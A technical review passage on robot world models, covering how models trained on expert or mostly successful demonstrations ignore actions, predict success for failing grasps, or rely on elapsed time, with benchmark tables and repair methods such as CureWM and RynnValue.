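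Each planning test starts from a recorded state. The goal is the state 25 steps later in the same episode, so it is reachable. The planner compares 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds of refinement, executes all 25 steps of the final sequence, and may then plan once more. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. The last column is for the true-state predictor that shares LeWorldModel's design.

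| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Antigoal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
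| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

When all three predictors were given true states, their success rates held steady or rose on every free-space variant and fell on every contact-rich one. Poor image processing therefore can't explain the whole failure. In free space, an agent's movement depends on little besides its own position and action, so a predictor can reuse what it learned. During contact, the result depends jointly on the agent, the object and the push.

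The image models' results on free-space variants are mixed. Much of their failure on Avoid-T more likely comes from how they represent the agent's position than from learning the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions, although Nam and colleagues present it as their leading example of the latter. The representation makes it hard for the planner to measure progress. In pixels, for example, moving a small agent changes very little of the image. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85 to 27 percent on Avoid-T, but its prediction error over five steps rose by only 42 percent. DriftWorld's success rate dropped to zero even though its prediction error fell by 29 percent. The true-state predictors also learned from equally biased Push-T data and succeeded at least 99 percent of the time.

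The relative growth of a prediction error can also mislead, because it depends on how large the error was at the start. On Stack-T, the error of the true-state predictor in the table rose 476-fold over five steps, but only from about 0.000005 to about 0.002. On Cube-Diagonal, the errors of two true-state predictors rose about a thousandfold, while the third's fell by 42 percent. The third had started with an error about a thousand times larger than the others', and all three ended between 0.03 and 0.053.

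Cube-Hop is an exception to the pattern in prediction errors. It involves no contact with the cube, yet the errors of two true-state predictors rose 14-fold and 30-fold over five steps, and 32-fold and 181-fold over 25. Planning with either predictor still worked better than on the base task. A planner needs only one action sequence that reaches the goal, and free-space tasks usually allow many.

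### Measuring the response to an action

To look for ignored actions directly, Nam and colleagues keep the state fixed and change only the action. Their sensitivity score is

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖,

where a is the recorded action, a′ runs over a fixed set of nine alternatives, and φ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. A model that ignores the action scores 0. In all four base tasks, scores were lower where the expert's goal left it little choice, such as near the gap in TwoRoom or on the way to the block in Push-T. This fits the derivation above.

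However, an accurate model can get a low score near a wall, where several actions may have the same result. Nam and colleagues don't compare the score with how much the simulator's next state changes, and they describe the measurement only for LeWorldModel, in units of its internal representation that have no fixed physical size. On the line, a model that swaps left and right would also score as high as a perfect one, because it responds to the action as strongly, even though every prediction it makes is wrong.

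*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) reports a case in which a world model responded strongly but wrongly to actions. When the same robot movements were written in a second notation that carried almost the same information, the model selected the right action for a goal in 15 percent of trials, down from 53 percent. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines controllability as responding correctly to interventions, so taking actions as input is not enough to make a model controllable.

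A better test checks whether changing the action changes the prediction in the correct direction. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) varied the steering input to two driving models in 40 recorded scenes and measured how far the predicted scene shifted sideways. For a diffusion model, which generates the future by gradually removing noise, steering and shift had a rank correlation of 0.81. In the 18 scenes where the shift was large enough to detect, it was always in the correct direction. For a model that predicted the future directly by regression, the correlation was −0.18. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends a similar test with two action sequences that differ at one step, and observes that most benchmarks measure only the quality of the output.

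Researchers who have recordings but no simulator can test whether a model uses actions by giving it the wrong ones and seeing whether its predictions get worse. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, did this with video models trained on about 53,000 recordings of a robot arm. They repeated each rollout with the actions from another clip, keeping everything else the same, including the random noise. On new clips from the same dataset, pixel error rose by 62 to 102 percent across seven kinds of model, so these models do use the actions. On recordings from other robot setups, it rose by only 20 to 26 percent.

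The models may well use actions less in unfamiliar settings, but the drop in these percentages overstates the difference. Errors on the other setups were already two to three times as large, so the same absolute increase would be a smaller percentage. The actual increase was about a third smaller. The replacement actions on the other setups also came from clips of the same task, so they were probably more like the originals. On the line, swapping actions between random steps changes only about 4 percent of them, and even a perfect model's mean squared error would rise from 0 to just 0.16. Shuffling is therefore a weak test on repetitive logs, where models are most likely to ignore the action.

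### Causal discovery restricted by time order

One way to repair the model is to remove inputs that don't affect the outcome. Zhu and colleagues' method, FOCUS, tests whether each variable at time t is still related to each variable at time t + 1 once the other variables at time t are known. If it isn't, FOCUS removes the first variable from the inputs used to predict the second. In the car example, knowing whether the wipers are on doesn't improve the prediction of the slowdown once the brake is known, provided the log contains some braking with the wipers off.

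This search is manageable because later events can't cause earlier ones. Every link must run from t to t + 1, so the method doesn't have to try every possible set of variables to hold fixed. The method also leaves the other variables at t + 1 out of that set, because holding a shared effect fixed can make unrelated causes look related. For example, among cars that reach the same speed, those on steeper hills have used more gas, even if gas and slope are otherwise independent.

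On a toy driving task, FOCUS classified links with an accuracy of 0.993. Accuracy fell to 0.65 when the tests also held the other variables at t + 1 fixed, and to 0.62 with a test that detects only linear relations. Zhu and colleagues then added the learned structure to MOPO, an offline method that plans in a world model and lowers rewards where the model is uncertain. The table gives average returns.

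| Log | FOCUS, driving | MOPO, driving | FOCUS, pendulum | MOPO, pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 68.1 | −30.3 | 23.5 | 8.5 |
| One partly trained policy | −58.9 | −50.1 | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| Steps from throughout a policy's training | 86.2 | 46.2 | 49.2 | 43.4 |

FOCUS needs data in which the variables vary independently enough for its test to separate them. It fails on the second driving log, which comes from a single policy that keeps the car's speed nearly constant, so the sideways and forward parts of the velocity largely determine each other. In the extreme case, where the state fully determines the action, the action would add no information and the test would remove it from the model. FOCUS also needs measured variables with separate meanings and no important hidden causes. Its theoretical guarantee covers linear models and assumes that the true structure is known.

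*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to learned features instead of raw variables. It uses a matrix to link features of the current state and action to features of the next state, and sets many of the matrix's entries to zero based on independence tests. It assumes that the pattern of links is the same in training and use, even if other conditions change. In one task, a cube's color predicts its position during training but not during testing.

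Across nine tasks under training conditions, BECAUSE succeeded 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for a version without causal discovery. On nine tasks with changed conditions, the rates were 43.0 and 33.2 percent. Removing the planner's pessimism instead lowered BECAUSE's success rate under changed conditions to 32.4 percent, so the two parts mattered about equally there. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that assuming causal links stay constant over time is a limitation.

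### Sparse mechanisms

Removing inputs also reduces how many combinations the log has to cover. Suppose there are 10 possible gripper positions, 10 block positions and 4 pushes, which makes 400 combinations. If the gripper's movement through free space depends only on its own position and the push, the model can learn it from the 40 combinations of those two inputs. A new goal can then lead to hundreds of full combinations that aren't in the log without requiring the model to learn anything new about how the gripper moves through free space.

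Nam and colleagues turn this into a conditional guarantee. They divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion and contact, and assume that within each regime every part of the next state depends on only a few inputs. If the model learns each of these local rules to within an error ε_k, and the new task uses only local inputs that the log covers, the total prediction error is at most the square root of the sum of the ε_k². For example, if each of four rules has an error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.02.

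The guarantee assumes that training has already found the right rules and that the model can identify which regime applies. Either may be impossible with only a log of expert behavior. The guarantee also offers little for Cube-Diagonal, where the contact is new. Tasks like that need data on the missing contacts, which methods that sample poorly covered combinations more often are meant to provide.

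### Inverse-dynamics losses

Another fix is to add an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small extra network to infer the action from the representations of two consecutive observations. The representation then has to keep whatever the action changed, such as the angle of a gripper that takes up few pixels.

Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, tested whether the benefit comes from matching each action to its result. They trained copies of the same video encoders with correct action-result pairs, with actions shuffled within a task, or with a loss for predicting the next representation from the action. They then discarded the extra networks and trained a new one to predict the action from each encoder's output. The table gives R² on four unfamiliar robot tasks. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always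 guessing the average action.

| Encoder | Before training | Correct pairs | Shuffled actions | Predicting the next representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 0.455 | 0.863 | 0.184 | 0.326 |
| VideoMAE (video) | 0.513 | 0.829 | 0.422 | 0.454 |
| Web-DINO (images) | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.063 | −0.071 |

All three encoders also did better with correct pairs than with shuffled ones across the full set of 26 unfamiliar tasks. The gain therefore comes from the correct pairing rather than the extra training, although the pairing helped the encoder pretrained on still images only a little.

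Even so, recovering an action from its result isn't the same as predicting the result of an action. *On the Capability Separation* shows that the ideal inverse model weights each action by how often the behavior policy chose it:

p(a | s, s′) = π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a) / T_π(s′ | s).

On the line, suppose that each step goes the wrong way 10 percent of the time. After a move to the left, the probability that the agent had chosen left is 0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 16 percent, so an ideal inverse model would predict that the agent had chosen right. If the policy had chosen both directions equally often, the probability would be 90 percent. An inverse-dynamics loss can therefore teach a model the policy habits that the loss is meant to counter, especially when actions have noisy or similar effects.

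AnyGoal compares LeWorldModel in planning with Sensorimotor World Model, which uses the same design but replaces one of the training losses with inverse dynamics. Both succeed 85 percent of the time on Push-T. On Avoid-T, Sensorimotor World Model keeps that rate, while LeWorldModel drops to 27 percent. On the contact-rich Stack-T, LeWorldModel succeeds 46 percent of the time and Sensorimotor World Model 32 percent. The two models also use different numbers of past observations, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

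Scardecchia and Yang found a smaller benefit for generated video. Training their image encoder with an added inverse-dynamics loss gave 11 percent lower pixel error on other robot setups than training the same design only to reconstruct images. A loss for predicting the next latent reduced the error about as much (12 percent). Yeom and colleagues found that using learned representations as training targets for a robot policy raised its success when objects had moved (based on single runs), but gave no clear overall gain outside the training conditions.

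## World models that predict success for actions that fail

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because the people recording them usually leave out failed attempts. In such data, a cup rises almost every time a gripper closes around it. A world model trained on this data may therefore predict that the cup will rise even when a policy closes the gripper too loosely. This is one case of a model predicting the usual outcome regardless of the action. It is especially harmful when engineers use the model to test a policy, because the policy's failures look like successes.

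### One action and one outcome per scene

If a log contains only one action per scene, a model can ignore the action, as with the agent that always steps right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models Dream of Success* for models that predict success or failure. For any such model that uses the action, another that sees only the scene has the same training loss.

Adding failed attempts doesn't always help. If the robot held the cup in every bright room and dropped it in every dark one, a model could predict the outcome from the lighting alone. The data must include different actions with different outcomes in the same scene. Suppose a firm grip on a cup succeeds and a loose grip on the same cup fails. A model that doesn't use the grip must give both attempts the same probability of success. Its total log loss is lowest when that probability is 1/2, at 2 log 2, or 1.39. A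 model that gives the firm grip a 95 percent chance of success and the loose grip 5 percent has a total loss of 0.10, so training favors using the grip.

The proof shows only that a model can fit the log without using the action. A trained network may still learn from related scenes what a loose grip does, so experiments have to measure how often the network predicts success for actions that fail.

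### Testing a policy on generated video

Testing a policy on a real robot takes many hours, and a person must reset the scene after each trial. With a world model, the policy receives one real image and chooses a few actions, the model generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses those images to choose its next actions. A person or an automated judge then decides from the video whether the robot succeeded. The policy's estimated success rate is the share of videos judged successful.

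A single false success can change the rest of the episode. In an example from *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a gripper misses an object, but the generated object rises with it anyway. The policy then sees the object in its gripper and starts to carry it, whereas a real robot's gripper would be empty.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define optimism bias as the share of rollouts that show success when the supplied actions should fail. They keep the first image of a successful episode and alter the actions so that the gripper squeezes too weakly, releases too early, lets the object slip on the way, oscillates during contact, tilts at the wrist or overshoots the object. An automated judge, which agreed with experts on more than 85 percent of test samples, decides whether the generated video shows the failure. The table shows seven of the 12 model configurations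 they tested.

| Model | Action input | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | Motor commands | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo, 2B, after extra training | Motor commands | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14B | Motor commands | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo, 14B, after extra training | Motor commands | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | Text | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0% | 56.4% |
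| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0% | 35.9% |

The extra training used mostly successful episodes from GR-1, a humanoid robot. It made both DreamDojo models much better at normal tasks, but the smaller one preserved less than half as many failures as before. Making the model larger didn't help either. The text-conditioned models aren't directly comparable with the others because they receive a written description of the faulty action, which may make the failure easier to depict.

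A model can also score high on preserving failures because it rarely shows success. The smaller DreamDojo completed only 14 percent of normal tasks before the extra training, which may account for part of its score of 48.7 percent.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues tested the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, even at the greatest strength they used, only 158 of 336 attempts failed. The robots and tasks were different, but some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as errors could be correct.

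### Why lower optimism is not a repair

Suppose a model rates the firm grip and the loose grip from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counts as predicting success. Optimism is the share of failing actions that the model rates above 0.5, and a false alarm is a successful action that it rates at 0.5 or lower.

| Model | Firm grip (succeeds) | Loose grip (fails) | Optimism | False alarms | Gap between ratings |
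|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| All ratings lowered | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Repaired | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

Lowering every rating by 0.5 removes all the optimism, but the model still rates both grips the same. A planner comparing them would have to choose at random, as it would with the original model. Only the repaired model rates the firm grip higher, which would lead the planner to choose it.

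AUROC measures this difference without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The first two models score 0.5, the same as guessing, and the third scores 1.

### Perturbing demonstrations and checking what happens

Xu and colleagues repair existing world models with CureWM, which is a different repair method from CURE. They keep the opening actions of a successful demonstration and alter the rest in one of MiraBench's six ways, at several strengths. They then run each altered sequence from the same starting point, in a simulator or on a robot, and label it by what happens, so a weaker grip that still holds the cup counts as a success. They continue the model's original training on the old data plus the new successes and failures.

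The main test used Cosmos Policy, a network that predicts a robot's actions, the resulting images and a value for how well the task will go. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation problems. For the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the procedure produced 242 failures and 580 successes for training. The official training data already included 300 failed policy runs among its 2,000 records, but the released model still rated failures as highly as successes.

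The baseline in the next table received the same number of extra training steps on the official data alone. The LIBERO-Goal test contained 484 failures and 1,196 successes. Both came from demonstrations that the researchers hadn't altered for training, although most of those demonstrations were in the official data.

| Tasks | Optimism, baseline | Optimism, CureWM | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, CureWM | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, CureWM |
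|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% | 30.2% | 0.495 | 0.743 | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% | 47.7% | 0.522 | 0.629 | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% | 37.4% | 0.466 | 0.587 | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.483 | 0.493 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline rated 80 percent of failures above 0.5 but only 69 percent of successes, so a high rating was no evidence that an action would work. With CureWM, the shares fell to 30 percent of failures and 62 percent of successes. The 30 percent figure comes from the best of four training runs. The average across the four was 38 percent, and the worst was 43 percent.

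The model never trained on altered demonstrations from the other three sets of tasks. It improved somewhat on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, but not on LIBERO-10. Its optimism on LIBERO-10 was only 2.5 percent, but it also rated 99 percent of successes as failures. Training discounts the value of a success by the time remaining, which may explain the low ratings. If the discount factor of 0.99 applies at every step, even a success that is certain but 69 steps away has a value below 0.5. Discounting alone doesn't explain why the AUROC is near chance.

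The repair also worked unevenly across the kinds of failure in LIBERO-Goal. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed near 0.5 for oscillation during contact. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false alarm rate nearly doubled, from 35 to 68 percent. The model may have learned to associate tilted wrists with failure in general. But average AUROC also rose from 0.54 to 0.71 among attempts with the same kind and strength of alteration, so the model learned more than which alterations tend to fail.

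The generated video improved less than the value. For tilted wrists in the first half of the test data, the share of failures with a high value fell from 94 to 24 percent. The share with a video that looked like a success fell only from 100 to 82 percent, so a judge who watched those videos would still overrate the policy.

### Perturbed demonstrations against fresh failures

A simpler way to get failures is to run a policy until it makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues ran one for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 failures. They trained one model with 140 of these and another with 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Both training sets had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successes and the same official data, and both models trained for 7,500 steps. The table shows average values on the 484 test failures and their successful counterparts.

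| Training data | Value of failures | Value of successes | Gap | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| With fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| With altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

The fresh failures lowered optimism by 12 points, but mostly by lowering all the values, much like the second model in the grip example. The altered demonstrations lowered the value of failures by 0.131 and the value of successes by only 0.010.

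One likely reason is that an altered demonstration matches a successful one up to the moment of the mistake, so the difference in outcome comes from the later actions. Only 69 of the 140 fresh failures had a recorded success from the same starting state, and even those pairs differed from the first action. But the test favored the altered demonstrations because its failures came from the same six alterations, so the experiment doesn't show which data would better prepare a model for the mistakes policies make on their own.

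Checking the outcomes of the altered demonstrations also mattered. In another run, Xu and colleagues labeled them all as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10 percent, compared with 17 percent for CureWM. But the average value of successful actions dropped to 0.147, and the gap on the test data was only 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

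Better predictions didn't make the robot more successful. On LIBERO, it completed 96.6 percent of tasks with the repair and 96.8 percent with the baseline. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, an early version of the repair cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, so training on failed attempts can teach it to imitate them. With failed actions excluded from the training for choosing actions, the robot opened the drawer 20 times.

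### Tests on a physical robot

Xu and colleagues repeated the repair on the video world model Ctrl-World, using a robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They trained the model on 31 normal successes plus altered attempts, of which 90 failed and 24 succeeded. They trained the baseline for just as long on the normal successes alone.

Each prediction was scored by comparing its final image with photographs of a real success and a real failure. Across two tests with 15 failing action sequences each, the baseline's prediction was closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases, and the repaired model's in 10 of 30. When only the 24 successful altered attempts were added to the baseline's data, its predictions were still closer to the success in all 15 cases of the first test, so those extra successes alone don't explain the improvement.

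Three people also judged the videos from the first test without knowing which model had made each one. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 failing sequences looked successful in the model's videos before the repair, and none did afterward. The image comparison had counted 13 and 6, so it overstated how often both versions predicted success for failing sequences. The comparison also requires photographs of the real outcome, which a robot wouldn't have before acting. Repairing the model on the cup task didn't improve its predictions about picking up cubes.

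### How false successes distort policy comparisons

*World Models Dream of Success* doesn't test whether the repair improves the rankings of policies. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different world model as an evaluator. They ran four policies on three simulated two-armed tasks, for 240 episodes in all, and gave the recorded actions to their model and to Ctrl-World. People then judged the generated videos without knowing which model made them.

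Of the 144 episodes that actually failed, Ctrl-World predicted success in 26 and DreamTrue in 12. Ctrl-World's estimated success rates were off by an average of 12.92 percentage points in either direction, and DreamTrue's by 7.08. Ctrl-World's estimates were 5.42 points too high on average, compared with 0.42 for DreamTrue. Each rate came from only ten episodes, so one wrong video could change it by 10 points.

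DreamTrue also trains on altered actions, but without running them. A second network, trained on people's labels of faulty videos, penalizes visible errors such as an object that rises after a missed grasp. In a separate test with altered actions, this training reduced the share of videos with faulty interactions from 48 to 6 percent. The second network receives the video without the intended actions, so it may find no visible error to penalize when the world model wrongly turns a near miss into a convincing grasp. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a world model on altered actions without running them, but scores both whether the video is physically plausible and whether the robot's movement matches the supplied actions.

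The comparison between DreamTrue and Ctrl-World doesn't isolate the effect of training on altered actions, because the two models differ in other ways.

An average error doesn't show which policies benefit from false successes. Suppose a world model shows success in 90 percent of the episodes that would really succeed and in 30 percent of those that would fail. A policy with a true success rate p then gets an estimate of

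0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

The world model predicts a 42 percent success rate for a weak policy that actually succeeds 20 percent of the time, and 78 percent for a strong policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The predicted gap between them is 36 points instead of 60, because the weak policy fails more often and so gives the model more failures to mispredict as successes.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they let policies act on generated images. Ctrl-World and their own unrepaired model overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made the gap between weak and strong policies look smaller. Their repair, GroundedDream, trains on the successes and failures of real policies and compares each generated video with a recording of the same actions.

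In one test, a bowl was moved outside the range of positions in the repair data. A policy that had succeeded in 17 of 25 trials with familiar positions failed in all 25 new trials. The unrepaired model still predicted a 36 percent success rate, down from 60 percent for familiar positions. The repaired model predicted 4 percent, down from 64 percent.

A high correlation between estimated and true success rates doesn't rule out this problem. In the example with 0.3 + 0.6p, the correlation is 1. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. Without simulated failures in the training data, the best-fitting line was 0.76p + 18.41, with p in percent, so a policy that always failed would get an estimated success rate of about 18 percent. Adding the failures changed the line to 0.82p + 10.53, which lowered that estimate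 to about 11 percent, but the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95.

The automated judge can also count failures as successes. In a test on ordinary simulator videos, the judge in *GroundedDream* accepted 24 of 224 failures. At that rate, a policy that always fails would have a measured success rate of about 11 percent even with a perfect world model. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows cases in which GPT-4o gave high scores to videos where the scene hardly changed.

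*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the conditions under which policies start to fail. It searched for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeds less often in one than in the other, for example because a basket is in a different place. In 95.2 percent of the tests on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models underestimated the drop in success rate.

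A world model can correctly predict that a policy will fail and still mislead an engineer about the cause. In one example, the real robot picks up a cloth and drops it, while the robot in the generated video reaches for the basket instead. Both episodes count as failures, but the engineer watching the generated video might conclude that the policy chose the wrong object, when the actual problem was its grip.

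## Models that use elapsed time in place of the state

Successful demonstrations of a task tend to follow a similar schedule. If a robot usually reaches for a cup in the first two seconds, lifts it by the fifth and sets it down by the eighth, the time since the start of the episode predicts where the cup is. A model can learn this schedule instead of how the robot's actions move the cup. Its predictions fail when a policy or planner works at a different pace.

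### An agent that never waits

Suppose every logged agent starts at cell 0 and moves one cell to the right at each step. Two rules fit this log perfectly. Under the first, the agent's position equals the number of steps elapsed. Under the second, it equals the previous position plus the action, where moving right counts as 1 and waiting as 0. Suppose a planner then considers a ten-step plan with three waits and seven moves to the right. The agent would end at cell 7, but the first rule predicts cell 10, as it does for every ten-step plan.

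A model that ignores the action and always adds 1 to the last position also predicts cell 10. The two faults lead to different predictions when the agent has actually waited at cell 0 for three steps and then moves right.

| Rule | End of the ten-step plan | Next cell after three real waits and one move |
|---|---|---|
| Steps elapsed | 10 | 4 |
| Last position + 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Last position + action | 7 | 1 |
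| True position | 7 | 1 |

Replanning from a new image helps the second rule because the rule starts again from the agent's real position, but it doesn't help the clock rule, which ignores position.

Starting the logged agents in different cells would not remove the ambiguity, because "starting cell plus steps elapsed" would still fit the data. The agents have to vary their pace, and a little variation helps little. If they wait at a random 1 percent of steps, 37 percent of episodes are still exactly on schedule at step 100, and 90 percent are at step 10, so tests of short predictions could easily miss the fault.

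Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if a task has a fixed start and no randomness, the best policy can depend on time alone, and that such a policy can be easier to learn than one that reacts to the state.

### How a model can tell the time

Removing the step number from a model's inputs doesn't necessarily hide the elapsed time from it. Most of the evidence comes from progress estimators, which predict from a video how much of a task is complete or how much time remains. Engineers use them to supply rewards.

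| Route | How it reveals the time | Evidence that models use it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit input | The step number or elapsed seconds | Demonstrated in progress estimators |
| Position in the sequence | Later frames come later in the task | Demonstrated in progress estimators |
| Context length | The number of observations so far | Demonstrated in progress estimators that received only noise |
| Regular sampling | Equal gaps between frames | Demonstrated in progress estimators |
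| Visible cue | A timer on the screen | Demonstrated in game-playing agents, with other cues present |
| Padding | Copies of the first frame fill an incomplete history | Plausible only |

For a world model that a planner uses, every one of these routes is plausible, but none has a direct demonstration.

*Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence on context length by comparing neural networks with simple frame counting. The counting baseline ignores the images and predicts the average progress of the training videos at the same frame number. For example, with two training videos of 10 and 20 frames, it predicts 37.5 percent at frame 5, the average of 50 and 25 percent.

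De Boer and colleagues then replaced every frame with random noise. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from frame to frame, still came close to the counting baseline, so they must have kept track of how many frames had passed. On real videos of sports and cooking, two of these networks did about as badly as always guessing 50 percent, or worse. The experiment shows that a network can count frames, but not that it will whenever it has images. In a separate test, the networks' predictions on the same two datasets improved when they received pictures of the frame number instead of the video.

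The networks did learn from the images when the images clearly showed progress. On synthetic progress-bar videos of 19 to 145 frames, every network was more accurate than counting frames, which was off by an average of 12.9 percentage points.

The evidence that agents use visible cues to elapsed time comes from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents online on 47 levels, with rewards for moving forward. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes a timer, still reached the training target of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard also shows the score and the number of rings collected, so the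 timer may not account for the whole effect.

A model could use padding to infer elapsed time, because a history full of identical frames indicates that the episode has just begun. *RESTA* (2026), a method for training robots from demonstrations, pads histories this way when the policy is in use. However, it trains policies only on complete histories, so they could not have learned this cue.

A policy that receives a history does not necessarily depend on the history's length. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 robot policies on histories of up to ten steps, then limited them to five. Success rates changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Limiting the policies to the current observation lowered success rates by up to 22 points, so the policies used recent history, but for something other than its exact length.

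### The same curve for every video

RynnValue, a progress estimator, takes a written instruction and eight video frames and predicts how many seconds remain until a robot completes the task. If the frames are 5 seconds apart and the last one shows the completed task, the correct answers are 35, 30, 25 and so on down to 0. A model that has learned this pattern can predict the same countdown for any video, including one in which the robot drops the object halfway through.

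Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, identify three shortcuts of this kind and counter each one during training:

- **Regular intervals.** They sample frames at random times, so the remaining time no longer falls by equal amounts.
- **Frame order.** They present half of the training sequences in random order. The other half mostly run forward but sometimes jump back.
- **Earlier estimates.** The model has special tokens that collect the information for each frame's estimate. A restriction on attention stops these tokens from reading those of other frames, so the model can't simply continue a curve it has already begun. Later images can't read the tokens either, which closes an indirect route.

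The test set contained 976 failed, mediocre and successful robot trajectories from six datasets that the model had not trained on. Huang and colleagues ranked the trajectories for each task by the predicted time remaining at the last frame, then compared the ranking with human labels. Kendall's τ is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if equal numbers of pairs are right and wrong. The last column converts τ into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

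| Training | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.704 | 85% |
| Without restricted attention | 0.611 | 81% |
| With regular intervals | 0.207 | 60% |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 | 58% |

A model that outputs the same curve for every video predicts almost no time remaining at the end of each one, whether it shows a failure or a success, which would explain the two lowest scores. Random intervals and shuffling seem to depend on each other, since leaving out either one removed most of the benefit.

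The case for restricted attention is weaker. Leaving out the training on written descriptions, which is unrelated to elapsed time, reduced τ to 0.622, almost as low as leaving out the restriction. After training, the model also ranked trajectories better without the restriction (0.704) than with it (0.646). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking based on the last frame can't establish whether the estimates respond to a setback midway through a video, but they show one real recording in which the estimate worsens as the robot moves away from its goal.

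*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) found that general-purpose vision-language models estimated progress poorly when frames were in their original order and much better when they were shuffled. Other methods create examples in which time passes without progress. According to *Event2Reward* (2026), ReWiND reverses parts of demonstrations to imitate setbacks, while WVM also repeats frames so that progress stays level.

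Discarding the whole history would remove information that a model may need. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested five progress estimators without context from earlier in the episode. In a task with eight identical presses, they gave nearly the same value after each press because the images looked alike. Supplying the context cut their errors by about four fifths across the tests. In the pressing task, the number of completed presses is part of the state. Elapsed time is only a proxy for that number, and it becomes a bad one if the robot pauses.

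### Waiting in a video model

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to the waiting test in a world model, in *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*. They trained a pretrained video model to compress the motion in a clip into a short code, then regenerate the clip from its first frame and that code. In the test clip, a robot's left arm picks up a tissue. They also made a still version by repeating the first frame, so its code should represent no movement.

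After 2,000 training steps on ordinary clips, neither code affected the model's output. The model showed the arm reaching for a cup in both cases, although the arm should have picked up the tissue in one and stayed still in the other.

To fix this, Li and colleagues train the model on pairs of clips that share a first frame but differ in timing. The second clip might stand still, pause halfway, change speed or run backward. They also give the model the same random noise for both clips, so any difference between the videos must come from the code. After 2,000 steps of this training, the code for no motion produced a motionless video, but the other code still sent the arm to the cup. After 13,000 steps, both videos ended correctly.

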